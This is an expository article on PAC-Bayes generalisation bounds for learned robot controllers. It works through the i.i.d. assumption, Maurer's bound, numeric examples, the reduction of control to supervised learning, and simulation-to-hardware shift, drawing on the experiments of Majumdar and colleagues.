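# Guarantees for learned policies in new environments: domain adaptation and PAC-Bayes bounds when the data are not i.i.d.

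## The i.i.d. assumption and the PAC-Bayes bound

A generalisation guarantee for a learned policy is an upper limit on how often the policy will fail in new environments, together with a probability that the limit is correct. The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, where researchers used it for classifiers long before anyone applied it to robots. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) write in *PAC-Bayes Control* that, to their knowledge, their results are the first attempt to provide such guarantees for learned controllers of robots with continuous states and actions, complicated dynamics and rich sensor input such as depth images.

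Suppose an engineer has fifty candidate controllers for a small wheeled robot that must cross a room without hitting anything. She runs all fifty in 1,000 simulated rooms and keeps the one that collides least, which hits something in 80 of them. She now needs to estimate how often it will collide in other rooms. The thousand rooms are only a sample, so the true rate may differ from the observed 8%. It is probably higher, because she chose the controller for doing well in these particular rooms, and part of what she selected for was luck.

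An environment is everything outside the policy that affects a run: the obstacles, the object to grasp, the lighting, the wind, the physics, the starting position. A policy, often called a controller, is a rule that maps observations to actions, and is usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete run of a policy in one environment. Its cost is a number from 0 to 1, here 1 for a collision and 0 for a clean crossing. Majumdar and colleagues put all the randomness into the environment, so a given policy always produces the same rollout in a given environment. They require only that the cost can be computed in each training environment, by simulation or by running the hardware. The training cost is the average over the training environments, 0.08 in the example. The expected cost, or true cost, is the average over the whole distribution of environments. Nobody can observe the expected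 cost, but a guarantee limits how far it can exceed the training cost.

### Independence and identical distribution

The usual bounds assume that all the environments, both the thousand used for training and any new ones, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). These two assumptions fail for different reasons.

Independence means that no environment carries information about another. Suppose the engineer has too few rooms, so she creates a thousand environments by arranging furniture fifty ways in each of twenty floor plans. A controller that cannot get through one narrow doorway may now fail in up to fifty environments, and all 80 collisions may come from two floor plans. Her evidence about floor plans is therefore closer to twenty independent samples than to a thousand.

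Identical distribution means that every environment, including those the robot encounters after deployment, comes from the same distribution. This assumption fails when the simulated rooms all have matt walls but the customer's building has glass partitions, which depth sensors detect poorly. It fails even if the thousand simulated rooms are independent of one another.

Dependence costs sample size. The related rooms still bear on the right question; they are just worth fewer rooms than their number suggests, and a bound of the same general shape survives if someone can limit how strong the dependence is. (That is often the hard part: Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, point out that the constants describing the dependence are usually unknown in practice, and that a wrong guess about them invalidates the bound.)

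Distribution shift is a different kind of problem, because more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Suppose one in ten rooms in the customer's building has glass walls, where the controller always collides, and the rest resemble the matt-walled training rooms. If the controller's true cost in matt-walled rooms is 0.13, its cost in the building is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1, or about 0.22. Data from more matt-walled rooms would not reveal this increase. Any guarantee for the building needs information about the shift, such as some data from the building or a defensible limit on how much it can differ from the simulator. In an extension of their method, Majumdar and colleagues assume a limit on the divergence between the two distributions.

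### The price of choosing: prior, posterior and KL divergence

Suppose for the moment that both halves of the assumption hold. How much should the engineer add to 0.08?

If she had had only one controller from the start, she could have used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its mean. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/2N) to the observed average, where N is the number of environments and δ is the probability of error she is willing to accept. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.048 and the limit is 0.128. But she picked the best of fifty controllers after seeing the results, and each of them had its own chance of looking better than it is. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains the standard correction, the union bound, which adds up the fifty chances of error. This changes ln(1/δ) to ln(50/δ)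 and raises the limit to 0.145.

This works for fifty controllers but not for neural networks, whose weights can take infinitely many values. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a more flexible term. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes results that hold up to a small error with high probability. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) wanted to let a designer put knowledge about the problem into a prior and still have a guarantee in every i.i.d. setting, even when the designer's beliefs are wrong.

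A prior is a probability distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing the training environments. A posterior is a distribution over policies that she chooses afterwards by any method, not necessarily Bayes' rule. When the posterior covers many policies, the robot samples one from it, and the guarantee applies to the average cost under that random choice. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a guarantee of this kind for classifiers sampled from a posterior. When the posterior puts all its weight on one controller, as in the example, the guarantee applies to that controller.

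The price of choosing is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the prior to the posterior. For a finite set of policies it is

KL(posterior, prior) = Σ posterior(h) · ln[ posterior(h) / prior(h) ],

with the sum running over all policies h. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior and positive otherwise. With a uniform prior over fifty controllers, each has prior probability 1/50, and a posterior concentrated on one of them gives ln(1 ÷ 1/50) = ln 50 ≈ 3.91, the same ln 50 as before. A posterior spread evenly over the five best controllers would cost only ln 10 ≈ 2.30. So hedging is cheaper than committing, though it pays only if the five are about equally good.

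The KL divergence is infinite when the posterior assigns positive probability to something that had zero probability under the prior. Suppose the engineer identifies the problem from the 80 collisions and writes a fifty-first controller that avoids half of them. That controller had zero probability under the prior, so the bound guarantees nothing about it, however good it is. She can get a guarantee for it by running it in fresh rooms. She could also have reserved some prior probability for it, if she had been able to describe it in advance.

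### The bound and its proof

The form in common use today is due to Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. For costs between 0 and 1 and N ≥ 8 i.i.d. environments, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, every posterior satisfies

kl(training cost, true cost) ≤ [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N.

The small kl on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p and another with probability q:

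kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The left-hand side, kl, measures how far apart the two costs are. The engineer can compute the right-hand side, the complexity term, and the true cost is at most the largest q for which kl(0.08, q) does not exceed that term. Finding this q is called inverting the bound. There is no closed formula for it, but kl(0.08, q) rises steadily as q increases from 0.08, so a few lines of code can find it by trial.

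The bound holds for every posterior at once, so it still applies if the engineer looks at all her results and then chooses whichever posterior she likes best. However, she cannot use those results to choose the prior.

The proof is short, and it is worth following because each half of i.i.d. enters at a place one can point to.

For a single controller fixed in advance, the costs in the training rooms are random numbers with a common mean μ, the controller's true cost. Maurer shows that exp(N · kl(training cost, μ)), averaged over random draws of the training set, is at most 2√N, which is about 63 for a thousand rooms. This is a concentration inequality, because a training cost far from μ makes the exponential very large, and the average can stay this small only if such training costs are very rare.

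The same holds for each of the fifty controllers, and therefore for their average weighted by the prior. The prior has to be fixed before seeing the data because, if its weights depended on the data, we could not swap the order of averaging over controllers and averaging over training sets. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity whose mean is at most 63.25 exceeds a hundred times that, 6,325, with probability at most 1/100, which is the δ in the bound.

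The next step is to change the measure from the prior to the posterior. With fifty equal weights, this takes only arithmetic. If fifty nonnegative numbers have an average of at most 6,325, none of them can exceed fifty times 6,325, so the exponential for whichever controller the engineer picks is at most about 316,000. For general distributions, the same step uses a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, in which the posterior average of any function f is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(f). Because kl is convex, the average over policies can then be moved inside it. Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the bound.

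The proof uses independence only in the concentration inequality. To get the 2√N, Maurer multiplies the probabilities for the separate rooms to get the probability of a whole pattern of successes and failures, and this product is correct only if the rooms are independent. In the extreme case where all thousand rooms are copies of one room, the training cost is either 0 or 1, never near a μ of 0.1, and the average of the exponential is enormous. Alquier makes the same point about PAC-Bayes bounds in general: the i.i.d. assumption serves to control an exponential average of this type, and the rest of the proof still holds if the average can be controlled another way, for example with a version of Hoeffding's inequality for time series. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) goes further and lists three usual assumptions that the basic inequality does not need: a prior chosen without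 data, a bounded loss and i.i.d. data. These assumptions are used later, to bound the exponential average.

The argument uses the assumption of identical distribution twice. The first use is in the concentration inequality, where every room has the same mean failure rate μ. The assumption is usually not essential there. As Alquier notes, Hoeffding's inequality and most related inequalities still hold for independent data from different distributions, and the bound then limits the average failure rate over the distributions that produced the training rooms. The second use is after the proof, when we take μ as the failure rate in new rooms. The proof bounds the failure rate only under the training distribution, so if the new rooms come from a different distribution, the bound is still valid but doesn't apply to them.

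### Fifty controllers and a thousand rooms

The complexity term for the example has three parts:

- ln 50 = 3.912 for choosing one controller out of fifty;
- ln(1/δ) = ln 100 = 4.605 for 99% confidence;
- ln(2√1000) = ln 63.25 = 4.147, which is left over from the concentration inequality.

They add up to 12.664, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.01266. As a check, 50 × 100 × 63.25 is about 316,000, the number from the proof, and its natural logarithm is 12.66.

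Now for the inversion. At q = 0.13,

kl(0.08, 0.13) = 0.08 ln(0.08/0.13) + 0.92 ln(0.92/0.87) = −0.03884 + 0.05141 = 0.01257,

which is just inside the limit of 0.01266. At q = 0.131 the value is 0.01301, which is outside. The crossing lies at 0.1302. With 99% confidence, then, the controller that collided in 8% of the training rooms will collide in at most about 13% of new ones, provided that the rooms are i.i.d. The 99% refers to the draw of the training set. If many engineers repeated the whole exercise with fresh rooms, no more than about one in a hundred would end up with a limit that is too low, and she would have no way of telling from her data that she was the one.

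Many papers give a simpler formula. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the bound into

true cost ≤ training cost + √( [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / 2N ).

Here that is 0.08 + √0.00633 = 0.08 + 0.0796, or about 0.16. The formula needs no inversion and is easier to minimise during training. Majumdar and colleagues use it for that purpose, then compute the final figure by inversion. It is looser because it treats every cost as if it varied as much as a fair coin toss, while the results of a controller that fails 8% of the time vary much less. The difference grows as the training cost shrinks. With no collisions in the thousand rooms, the square-root form would give a bound of 0.080 on the true cost, and the inverted form 0.013.

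Other versions of the bound have different constants, which matter more than one might expect at this sample size. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) contains a short proof of a square-root version with ln(2N) in place of ln(2√N), and Maurer starts from an inverted version that also has ln(2N), with a divisor of N − 1. The table compares five versions on the same thousand rooms.

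| Version of the bound | Limit on the true cost |
|---|---|
| McAllester's early bound for general sets of predictors, as Alquier gives it | 0.210 |
| Square-root form in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* | 0.170 |
| Square-root form of Maurer's bound | 0.160 |
| Inverted form before Maurer's improvement | 0.138 |
| Maurer's bound, inverted | 0.130 |

The improvement is small, from 0.138 to 0.130, and Maurer himself called it "not spectacular", but it has no downside. He prefers to describe it in terms of δ, the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 samples, a bound that used to have a 1-in-100 chance of failing now has a chance of less than 1 in 10,000.

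The limit also depends on the prior. If the engineer had suspected from the start that one controller would win, she could have given it half the prior probability and divided the rest equally among the other forty-nine. If that controller had won, the KL term would have been ln 2 instead of ln 50, and the limit 0.123. If any other had won, the term would have been ln 98, and the limit 0.132. The guarantee holds in both cases, and the limit falls more if she is right than it rises if she is wrong, so this prior would have been a good choice unless her hunch was very unlikely to be right.

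With fifty controllers, though, the choice of prior can't change the bound much, because ln 50 is small next to 1,000. Alquier gives an example where the logarithm is large, a small image classifier with 100 hidden units, inputs of 100 by 100 pixels, and weights restricted to +1 and −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With a uniform prior, 10,000 training images and no training errors, the square-root formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the error rate. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not seem to follow from his formula.) Either value is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A million images would lower the bound to about 0.59, which is still worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

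With real-valued weights the uniform count is not even available, and designers usually take a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior around some starting point. A posterior that sits on one exact network is then infinitely far from the prior. The posterior has to have some width, and Alquier gives the price for d weights, a prior N(0, σ²) on each, and a posterior with mean vector m and variance s² on each:

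KL = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) · [ s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

The first term grows with distance from the starting point and the second with precision. If a network still works when its weights are perturbed, s can be large, and the KL divergence can be modest even when d is large. Useful bounds for neural network policies are possible only because of this, including the one that Majumdar and colleagues compute for a grasping robot.

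## Recasting a control problem as supervised learning

Maurer proved his bound for supervised learning, in which a data point might be a photograph and a hypothesis is a function that assigns a label to it. The calculation with fifty controllers and a thousand rooms applied the bound to robots without justification. That step needs justifying because a controller acts hundreds of times in a run, each action changes what the sensors pick up next, and nobody has a list of correct actions.

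In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, and the distribution of the data changes with the policy. For example, a robot that turns left earlier visits different places. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this setting, where the reward function stays fixed, with supervised learning, where the data distribution stays fixed and the loss changes with the predictor. Generalisation theorems need a fixed data distribution, so they do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, and *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same reason.

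Majumdar and colleagues solve this by treating each environment as a data point, rather than each state the robot visits. They call the result a reduction, meaning that it translates one problem into another so that theorems about the second apply to the first.

### The translation

| Supervised learning | Control |
|---|---|
| Input, such as a photograph | Environment E, such as a room |
| Hypothesis, which maps an input to a label | Rollout function of a policy π, which maps an environment to a trajectory |
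| Label | Trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run |
| Loss of the hypothesis on the input | Cost of the rollout in E |

The second row is where the work happens. One might expect the policy to be the hypothesis, since the policy is what the computer learns. But a policy maps observations to actions, and the observations depend on earlier actions. The rollout function takes in a whole room and returns the whole run. At each time step t, with x for the state of the robot, y for the observation and u for the action,

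y(t) = g(x(t); E),  u(t) = π(y(t)),  x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); E),

where g describes the sensors and f the dynamics. The environment includes the starting state, so repeating these three steps produces exactly one trajectory for each policy and room. The functions f and g may be as complicated as the simulator allows, and they never appear in the bound. Changing π changes the rollout function but not the distribution of rooms, because the room is there before the robot enters it.

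The problem has no list of correct trajectories, but it doesn't need one because the cost scores each trajectory directly.

Majumdar and colleagues prove their bound for policies in one sentence, which refers to the supervised-learning bound and the table. The controllers' results can be written in a spreadsheet with a row for each of the thousand rooms, a column for each of the fifty controllers, and a 0 or a 1 in every cell. Maurer's concentration inequality applies to one column at a time and requires the cells in that column to be i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1. The prior assigns fixed weights to the columns, and the change of measure replaces these weights with the posterior's. The one-sentence proof is enough because every line of the supervised-learning proof would be the same if the cells instead recorded the mistakes of fifty classifiers on a thousand photographs.

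### What to check before using it

The cells must lie between 0 and 1. Collisions satisfy this automatically, but energy use or tracking error may have no natural maximum. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) notes that most PAC-Bayes results assume a cap on the loss, and that a control engineer can impose one by letting the cost saturate. The bound then applies to the capped cost, and its margin grows in proportion to the cap. If crossing time is capped at 300 seconds, the margin of 0.08 from the square-root formula becomes 24 seconds. Some bounds replace the cap with an assumption about how widely the cost varies (a "sub-Gaussian" loss). According to the same paper, this is often unsuitable for dynamical systems, because one constant has to cover every controller, including the worst. A designer can exclude some bad controllers beforehand, as *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control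 with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) does by using neural controllers with built-in stability.

The engineer must be able to measure how any policy that the posterior might include performs in every training environment. Recorded data are usually not enough for this. She can score a new classifier on old photographs, but a recording of one controller crossing a room doesn't show what would happen to a controller that turned the other way at the first chair. The training set must therefore consist of environments that she can run again, such as simulator files or objects that she can put back on the table.

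Neither the prior nor any other design choice that shapes the set of policies may depend on the training environments. For their grasping robot, Majumdar and colleagues process depth images with a network that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and learn only the last three layers. They centre the prior for those layers near zero, because the middle of an object is a reasonable first guess at where to grasp it. Both choices are allowed because neither uses the 2,000 training objects.

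The cost must depend only on the policy and the environment. A policy may remember what it has observed during a run, but it must return to its initial state before the next one. If it keeps learning from one room to the next, its cost in room 600 also depends on the previous 599 rooms, and a single column in the spreadsheet can no longer represent it.

Randomness during the run, such as gusts of wind or motor noise, is usually made part of the environment. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, do this with a simulator that takes random numbers as input instead of generating them. If an action leads to state A with probability 1/3 and to state B otherwise, they draw a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and move to A when p is at most 1/3. A "scenario" is a starting state and all the random numbers for one run, drawn in advance and reused for every policy. With only 30 scenarios, Ng and Jordan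 trained controllers to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. They repeated the training ten times and tested each controller on 50 rides, and the longest route in all 500 rides was about 1.07 km. Wang and colleagues use the same construction under the name "peripheral random variables".

The simulator can reuse random numbers across policies but not across rooms. If it resets its random seed to the same value before every run, all thousand rooms get the same gusts, and the data are no longer independent. This mistake is easy to make because fixing the seed is otherwise good practice.

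Nobody can replay a gust on hardware, and Ng and Jordan note that physical trials with resets do not readily fit their method. For a finite set of controllers, the PAC-Bayes bound does not need the replay, because the concentration inequality applies to each controller separately. The gusts in a given room can therefore differ from one controller to the next. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) states a bound for a finite set of controllers, each with its own batch of trajectories. One controller may then beat another because it had calmer air, but the bound already accounts for the chance of selecting a controller that was lucky.

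### One rollout, one data point

N is the number of rooms, not the number of time steps, because the steps within a run are far from independent. A robot that hits a wall at step 60 was usually heading for it at step 59. In the obstacle course that Majumdar and colleagues simulate for a ground vehicle, each run lasts 100 time steps. If the engineer's runs are equally long, her thousand rooms produce 100,000 time steps. Using that number as N would lower the limit on the collision rate from 13% to about 8.5%, but the theory does not support the lower figure.

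The reduction avoids this problem by turning each run into one number before applying any theorem. Wang and colleagues state that they need independence only across episodes, and that the random variables within an episode may be correlated. The drawback is that N counts environments, so a ten-hour run adds no more to N than a ten-second run. Imitation learning often treats each observation-action pair as a data point instead, which makes N much larger but brings back the dependence between steps.

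A data point can also be larger than one run. Earlier, the engineer made a thousand environments by arranging furniture fifty ways in each of twenty floor plans. If she drew the floor plans independently and chose new furniture arrangements for each, she can treat a floor plan as the data point and the average cost over its fifty arrangements as the cost. That average is still between 0 and 1, the twenty data points are i.i.d., and Maurer's bound applies unchanged. But with N = 20 the complexity term is 10.71/20 = 0.535, and the upper limit on the collision rate is about 57%. This guarantee is correct but very weak. It is a useful baseline for more refined methods of handling dependence, which ought to do better.

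So the right unit is the smallest one whose draws are independent, and finding it requires knowing how the data were produced. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists several robotics papers since 2021 that use PAC-Bayes bounds for unseen environments, and calls the statistical properties of the data-generation process central to a meaningful guarantee.

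### Which theorems transfer

A theorem from supervised learning also applies to the control problem if its assumptions concern only the values of the loss and how the inputs are generated. Examples include Hoeffding's inequality, PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent inputs, and bounds for a test distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. In each case, an assumption about inputs such as photographs becomes an assumption about environments such as rooms, and someone has to check that it holds for those environments.

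In the closing section of the first version of their paper, from 2018, Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume i.i.d. environments and leave relaxing this assumption to future work. They note that researchers have relaxed it for supervised learning through domain adaptation and PAC-Bayes bounds for data that are not i.i.d., and write that the reduction "immediately allows us to port over such improvements". They also plan to study bounds other than PAC-Bayes, based on algorithmic stability and sample compression.

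The theorems do transfer "immediately", but their conditions can be harder to meet. Stability bounds, for example, apply if replacing one training environment barely changes the learned policy's costs. The standard proofs that a training algorithm is stable assume a smooth and often convex loss, but a collision cost is neither smooth nor convex.

Sample compression is easier to use, and it can cover some controllers built from the training data, while the PAC-Bayes bound did not cover the engineer's fifty-first controller. Suppose that, before seeing any results, the engineer had written a program that takes any five rooms and returns a controller. She can then search all thousand rooms for the five that produce the best controller. Suppose this controller collides in 40 of the other 995 rooms. There are about 8.25 × 10¹² ways to choose five rooms from a thousand, and for each choice, the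 remaining 995 rooms are fresh data for the resulting controller. A union bound over these choices contributes ln(8.25 × 10¹²) ≈ 29.7. Adding ln 100 and dividing by 995 gives 0.0345, and inverting gives an upper limit of about 11% on the collision rate. The guarantee holds only if the program builds the controller from the five rooms alone and the engineer doesn't adjust it after looking at the others.

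Results that rely on labels do not transfer to control problems. Some domain adaptation bounds use the rate at which two classifiers disagree on unlabelled inputs. This rate is informative about error because, when two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Two controllers can disagree without either being wrong, for example when they pass a pillar on different sides.

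The same problem affects majority voting, which Majumdar and colleagues mention as a way to turn a random choice of policy into a deterministic one. In classification, the majority can be wrong only when at least half of the voters are, so its error rate is at most twice their average error rate. But if controllers vote on each action, the robot may follow a trajectory that none of them would have produced alone, and their individual costs no longer limit its cost. Majumdar and colleagues leave the extension to control to future work, and it looks harder than applying an existing bound.

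Convexity fails for a similar reason. Average the parameters of a controller that passes on the left and one that passes on the right, and the result may drive straight into the pillar. A convex cost would have to be 0 at the average if it is 0 at both ends. (The training cost is still linear in the posterior probabilities, which helps when computing a posterior over a finite set.)

Theorems about a particular model class, such as networks of limited size, are more likely to mislead because they look as if they should transfer. Ng and Jordan give a counterexample with very simple policies, each of which always takes the same action. The robot moves to a good state or a bad one with probability 1/2 each, whatever it does, so every policy has the same true value. But there are infinitely many actions, and the simulator uses its random number p differently for each: action i leads to the bad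 state if p lies in a set Uᵢ of total length 1/2. Ng and Jordan choose these sets so that, for any finite list of random numbers, some Uᵢ contains none of them. However many scenarios the engineer draws, some action succeeds in all of them and still fails half the time in new ones. A guarantee therefore depends on the complexity of the rollout function in the table, which combines the policy with the dynamics. Ng and Jordan also show that when the number of actions is finite, a simple policy class is enough for a guarantee.

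Assuming smooth dynamics can restore results of this type. Wang and colleagues bound the gap between training and test reward for policies with a limited number of parameters, provided that a small change in state or action produces only a proportionally small change in the next state, and that the policy and reward are smooth in the same sense. Their bound can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and contact with an obstacle violates the smoothness assumption. The PAC-Bayes bound needs no smoothness. It also holds in Ng and Jordan's counterexample, because it adds a penalty for the lucky action's low prior probability. With 30 scenarios and 99% confidence, Maurer's bound implies that any action with this perfect but misleading record had a prior probability of at most about one in a million.

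### When the environment leaves something out

If the environment includes everything outside the policy that affects a run, the cost is a fixed function of policy and environment. The simulator and the customer's building can then differ only in how often each environment occurs, so any distribution shift is a change in the distribution of inputs.

In practice, E is whatever the simulator's files describe. Suppose they contain walls, furniture and a starting position, while the simulator uses one fixed value for the friction of the floor. The building has the same mix of rooms but polished floors, on which the robot brakes too late and hits something in a further 10% of rooms. The cost of the same policy in the "same" room has changed. With C_sim and C_real for the costs in simulation and on the real robot, the total change is

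[average of C_sim over the building's rooms − average of C_sim over the training rooms] + average of (C_real − C_sim) over the building's rooms.

Here the bracket is zero and the last term is 0.1. A scan of every room in the building would show no difference from the training set, and a bound based on the distance between the two distributions of rooms would add nothing to the 13%. We would need runs on the real floor, or knowledge about friction, to detect the missing 10%.

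The engineer can repair the definition by adding friction to E. If the simulator always used a coefficient of 0.8 and the building's floors have 0.5, the training distribution gives the building's environments zero probability. The KL divergence from the training distribution to the building's is then infinite, which correctly reflects the mismatch. If she retrains with friction drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, and the building's floors are spread uniformly between 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, which is large but finite. This repair works only for factors that someone has thought of and that the simulator models correctly.

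An error in the dynamics is also usually worse than an equal error in the starting state, because it recurs at every step. Wang and colleagues derive a bound for each case. Over a 100-step episode, if errors neither grow nor shrink as the robot moves, an error in the dynamics can change the total reward fifty times as much as an equal error in the starting state. They write that the bound for dynamics is larger whenever errors grow, but by their formulas this holds only while errors grow by less than a factor of two per step. In a simulated linear system, they shifted either the starting state or the dynamics by a random vector of length 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The gap between training and test reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when they shifted the starting state, but rose from 11 to 73,300 when they shifted the dynamics. This is a toy system, and a cost between 0 and 1 could not change that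 much, but the result suggests that omissions affecting the dynamics are the first to worry about.

Majumdar and colleagues tested one transfer from simulation to hardware, with a 75-gram drone that had to avoid cylinders in a netted area. They measured its response to steering commands, fitted a simple model of its dynamics, and trained a distribution over 100 controllers in 1,000 simulated environments. The bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6% with 99% confidence, but only for the simulated drone. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is encouraging but compatible with any true success rate from about 68% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The flights also tested only part of the gap between simulation and reality. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so the researchers computed its depth readings from motion-capture positions, and both training and test left out any errors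 that a real depth sensor would have made.

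## Computing a guarantee when the assumption holds

Suppose the training environments really are independent draws from the distribution in which the robot will work. Majumdar and colleagues then get from a set of environments to a guarantee in five steps:

1. Fix the prior over policies, the cost and the confidence level.
2. Draw N training environments.
3. Choose the posterior that minimises the training cost plus the square-root complexity term.
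4. Estimate the posterior's training cost by running policies sampled from it, and add a margin for the sampling error. (A finite set of policies doesn't need this step.)
5. Put the result into Maurer's bound and invert it.

The bound holds for every posterior at once, so step 3 does not have to find the exact minimum. A poor optimiser produces a worse policy and a looser bound, but the bound is still valid.

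### A finite set of policies

With fifty controllers, the engineer fills in the whole spreadsheet of costs before she optimises anything. The only unknowns are then the fifty posterior probabilities. The training cost is linear in them, but the square root can make the objective non-convex, and a solver might stop at a poor local minimum. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this by fixing the value of the square root, which they call λ. They then look for the lowest training cost among all posteriors with

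KL(posterior, prior) ≤ 2Nλ² − ln(2√N/δ).

This problem is convex, so standard software finds its global optimum. They solve it for 100 values of λ between 0 and 1 and keep the best result.

At the best λ, each controller's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−4Nλ × training cost). For the engineer's thousand rooms, λ is a little under 0.08 and 4Nλ is around 300. If two controllers have the same prior probability, one that collided in 90 rooms gets about a twentieth of the weight of one that collided in 80, so the optimal posterior spreads its weight only among controllers with nearly equal training costs.

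Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second through a 10-metre-square walled area containing 20 to 40 cylinders. A depth sensor measures the distance along 20 rays, and the vehicle steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so that it turns away from nearby obstacles. Five values of one steering parameter and ten of another give fifty policies. The prior is uniform, the cost is 1 for a collision within 100 time steps, and the confidence is 99%. They estimated the true costs from another 100,000 environments.

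| Training environments | Upper limit on the collision rate | Estimated true rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

The policies hardly improve as the number of environments N grows, but the bound gets tighter. With 100 environments, the complexity term is at least 0.076 even if the KL divergence is zero, so a bound of 0.178 is possible only if the training cost was below 0.05. The true cost was 0.087, which is within the bound but almost twice the training cost.

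A simulation takes about 0.01 seconds and solving a convex problem takes about 0.05 seconds, so the smallest case needs about a minute on one processor.

The drone's guarantee of 88.6% came from the same method. A trial counted as a success if the drone flew for five seconds at 2 metres per second without touching a cylinder or the net, then landed safely.

### Distributions over network weights

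For a neural network, Majumdar and colleagues use a Gaussian posterior with a separate mean and width for each weight. At every training step, they draw one set of weights from the posterior, run the resulting policy in the training environments, and adjust the means and widths by gradient descent to reduce the cost plus the complexity term.

Gradient descent needs a slope, and a collision cost has none. If a robot hits a table leg squarely, a slightly different weight still produces a collision, and the cost stays at 1. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train on a smooth substitute. For the vehicle, it is the negative of the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a narrower miss costs more than a wide one. This is legitimate because the bound doesn't depend on how anyone found the posterior. But the final calculation has to use the collision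 cost. A limit on the average rescaled distance, however tight, is not a limit on the collision rate. (A substitute that never falls below the real cost would give a valid limit, but usually a looser one.)

The average cost over a Gaussian has no formula, which is why step 4 is needed. After training, the designer draws L policies from the posterior, runs each in all N environments and averages the results. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the posterior's training cost is at most the largest q for which

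kl(sampled average, q) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/L.

She uses this q as the training cost in Maurer's bound, and the final limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The divisor is L rather than N × L because one policy's results in different rooms all depend on the same draw of weights, so each sampled policy counts as one data point.

For the vehicle, this version has ten free parameters instead of a choice among fifty rules. With 100 environments and L = 30,000, the guaranteed success rate was 77.6% and the estimated true rate was 92.5%. The finite set had a guarantee of 82.2% and a true rate of 91.3%. The more flexible policy was slightly better but had the weaker guarantee, so comparing only the guarantees would have led to choosing the worse policy.

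In the harder grasping experiment, a network takes a depth image of an object from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, and outputs the position and angle at which a simulated robot arm should grasp it. A grasp succeeds if it lifts the object more than 2 centimetres. For the substitute cost, Majumdar and colleagues tried 750 grasps on each training object, selected the one that tolerated the largest error in angle, and penalised the network for the distance between its grasp and that one. With 2,000 training objects and L = 1,000, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6% with 99% confidence. On 1,000 new objects, the robot succeeded 82.0% of the time.

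The same network trained without the complexity term reached 78.0%. This suggests that the term reduces overfitting, but a four-point difference on 1,000 objects, from what seems to be one training run for each version, is modest evidence.

The 1,000 test objects give a tighter guarantee on their own. The policy was fixed before anyone tried them, so the calculation needs no prior and no KL divergence from it. Inverting kl(0.18, q) ≤ ln(100)/1,000 gives a failure rate of at most 21.9%, so the guaranteed success rate is 78.1%, compared with 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. PAC-Bayes is still useful because it gives a guarantee from the training objects alone, with none held back, and a quantity to minimise during training. When fresh environments are easy to obtain, a held-out test will often give the tighter limit.

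### Choosing the prior

The KL divergence must be small for the guarantee to be tight. Suppose a designer has 2,000 environments and accepts a margin of 0.1 in the square-root formula at 99% confidence. The sum of the KL divergence and ln(2√2000/0.01) can then be at most 2 × 2,000 × 0.1² = 40. The logarithm is about 9.1, so the KL divergence can be at most about 31.

In a network with a million weights and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on each, moving every weight by 0.01 adds 5,000 to the KL divergence by Alquier's formula. The posterior can therefore differ only slightly from the prior, so for a large network the prior must contain nearly everything useful before training. The grasping result fits this, since the published limit implies a KL divergence of only about 11 if the training cost was close to the test cost of 0.18. The prior already favoured grasps near the middle of the object,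 and training changed it little.

Majumdar and colleagues thought better priors were the most promising way to improve their bounds. They suggested building a physics model or an existing controller into the prior, or learning the prior from human demonstrations. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) took up the last idea in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*.

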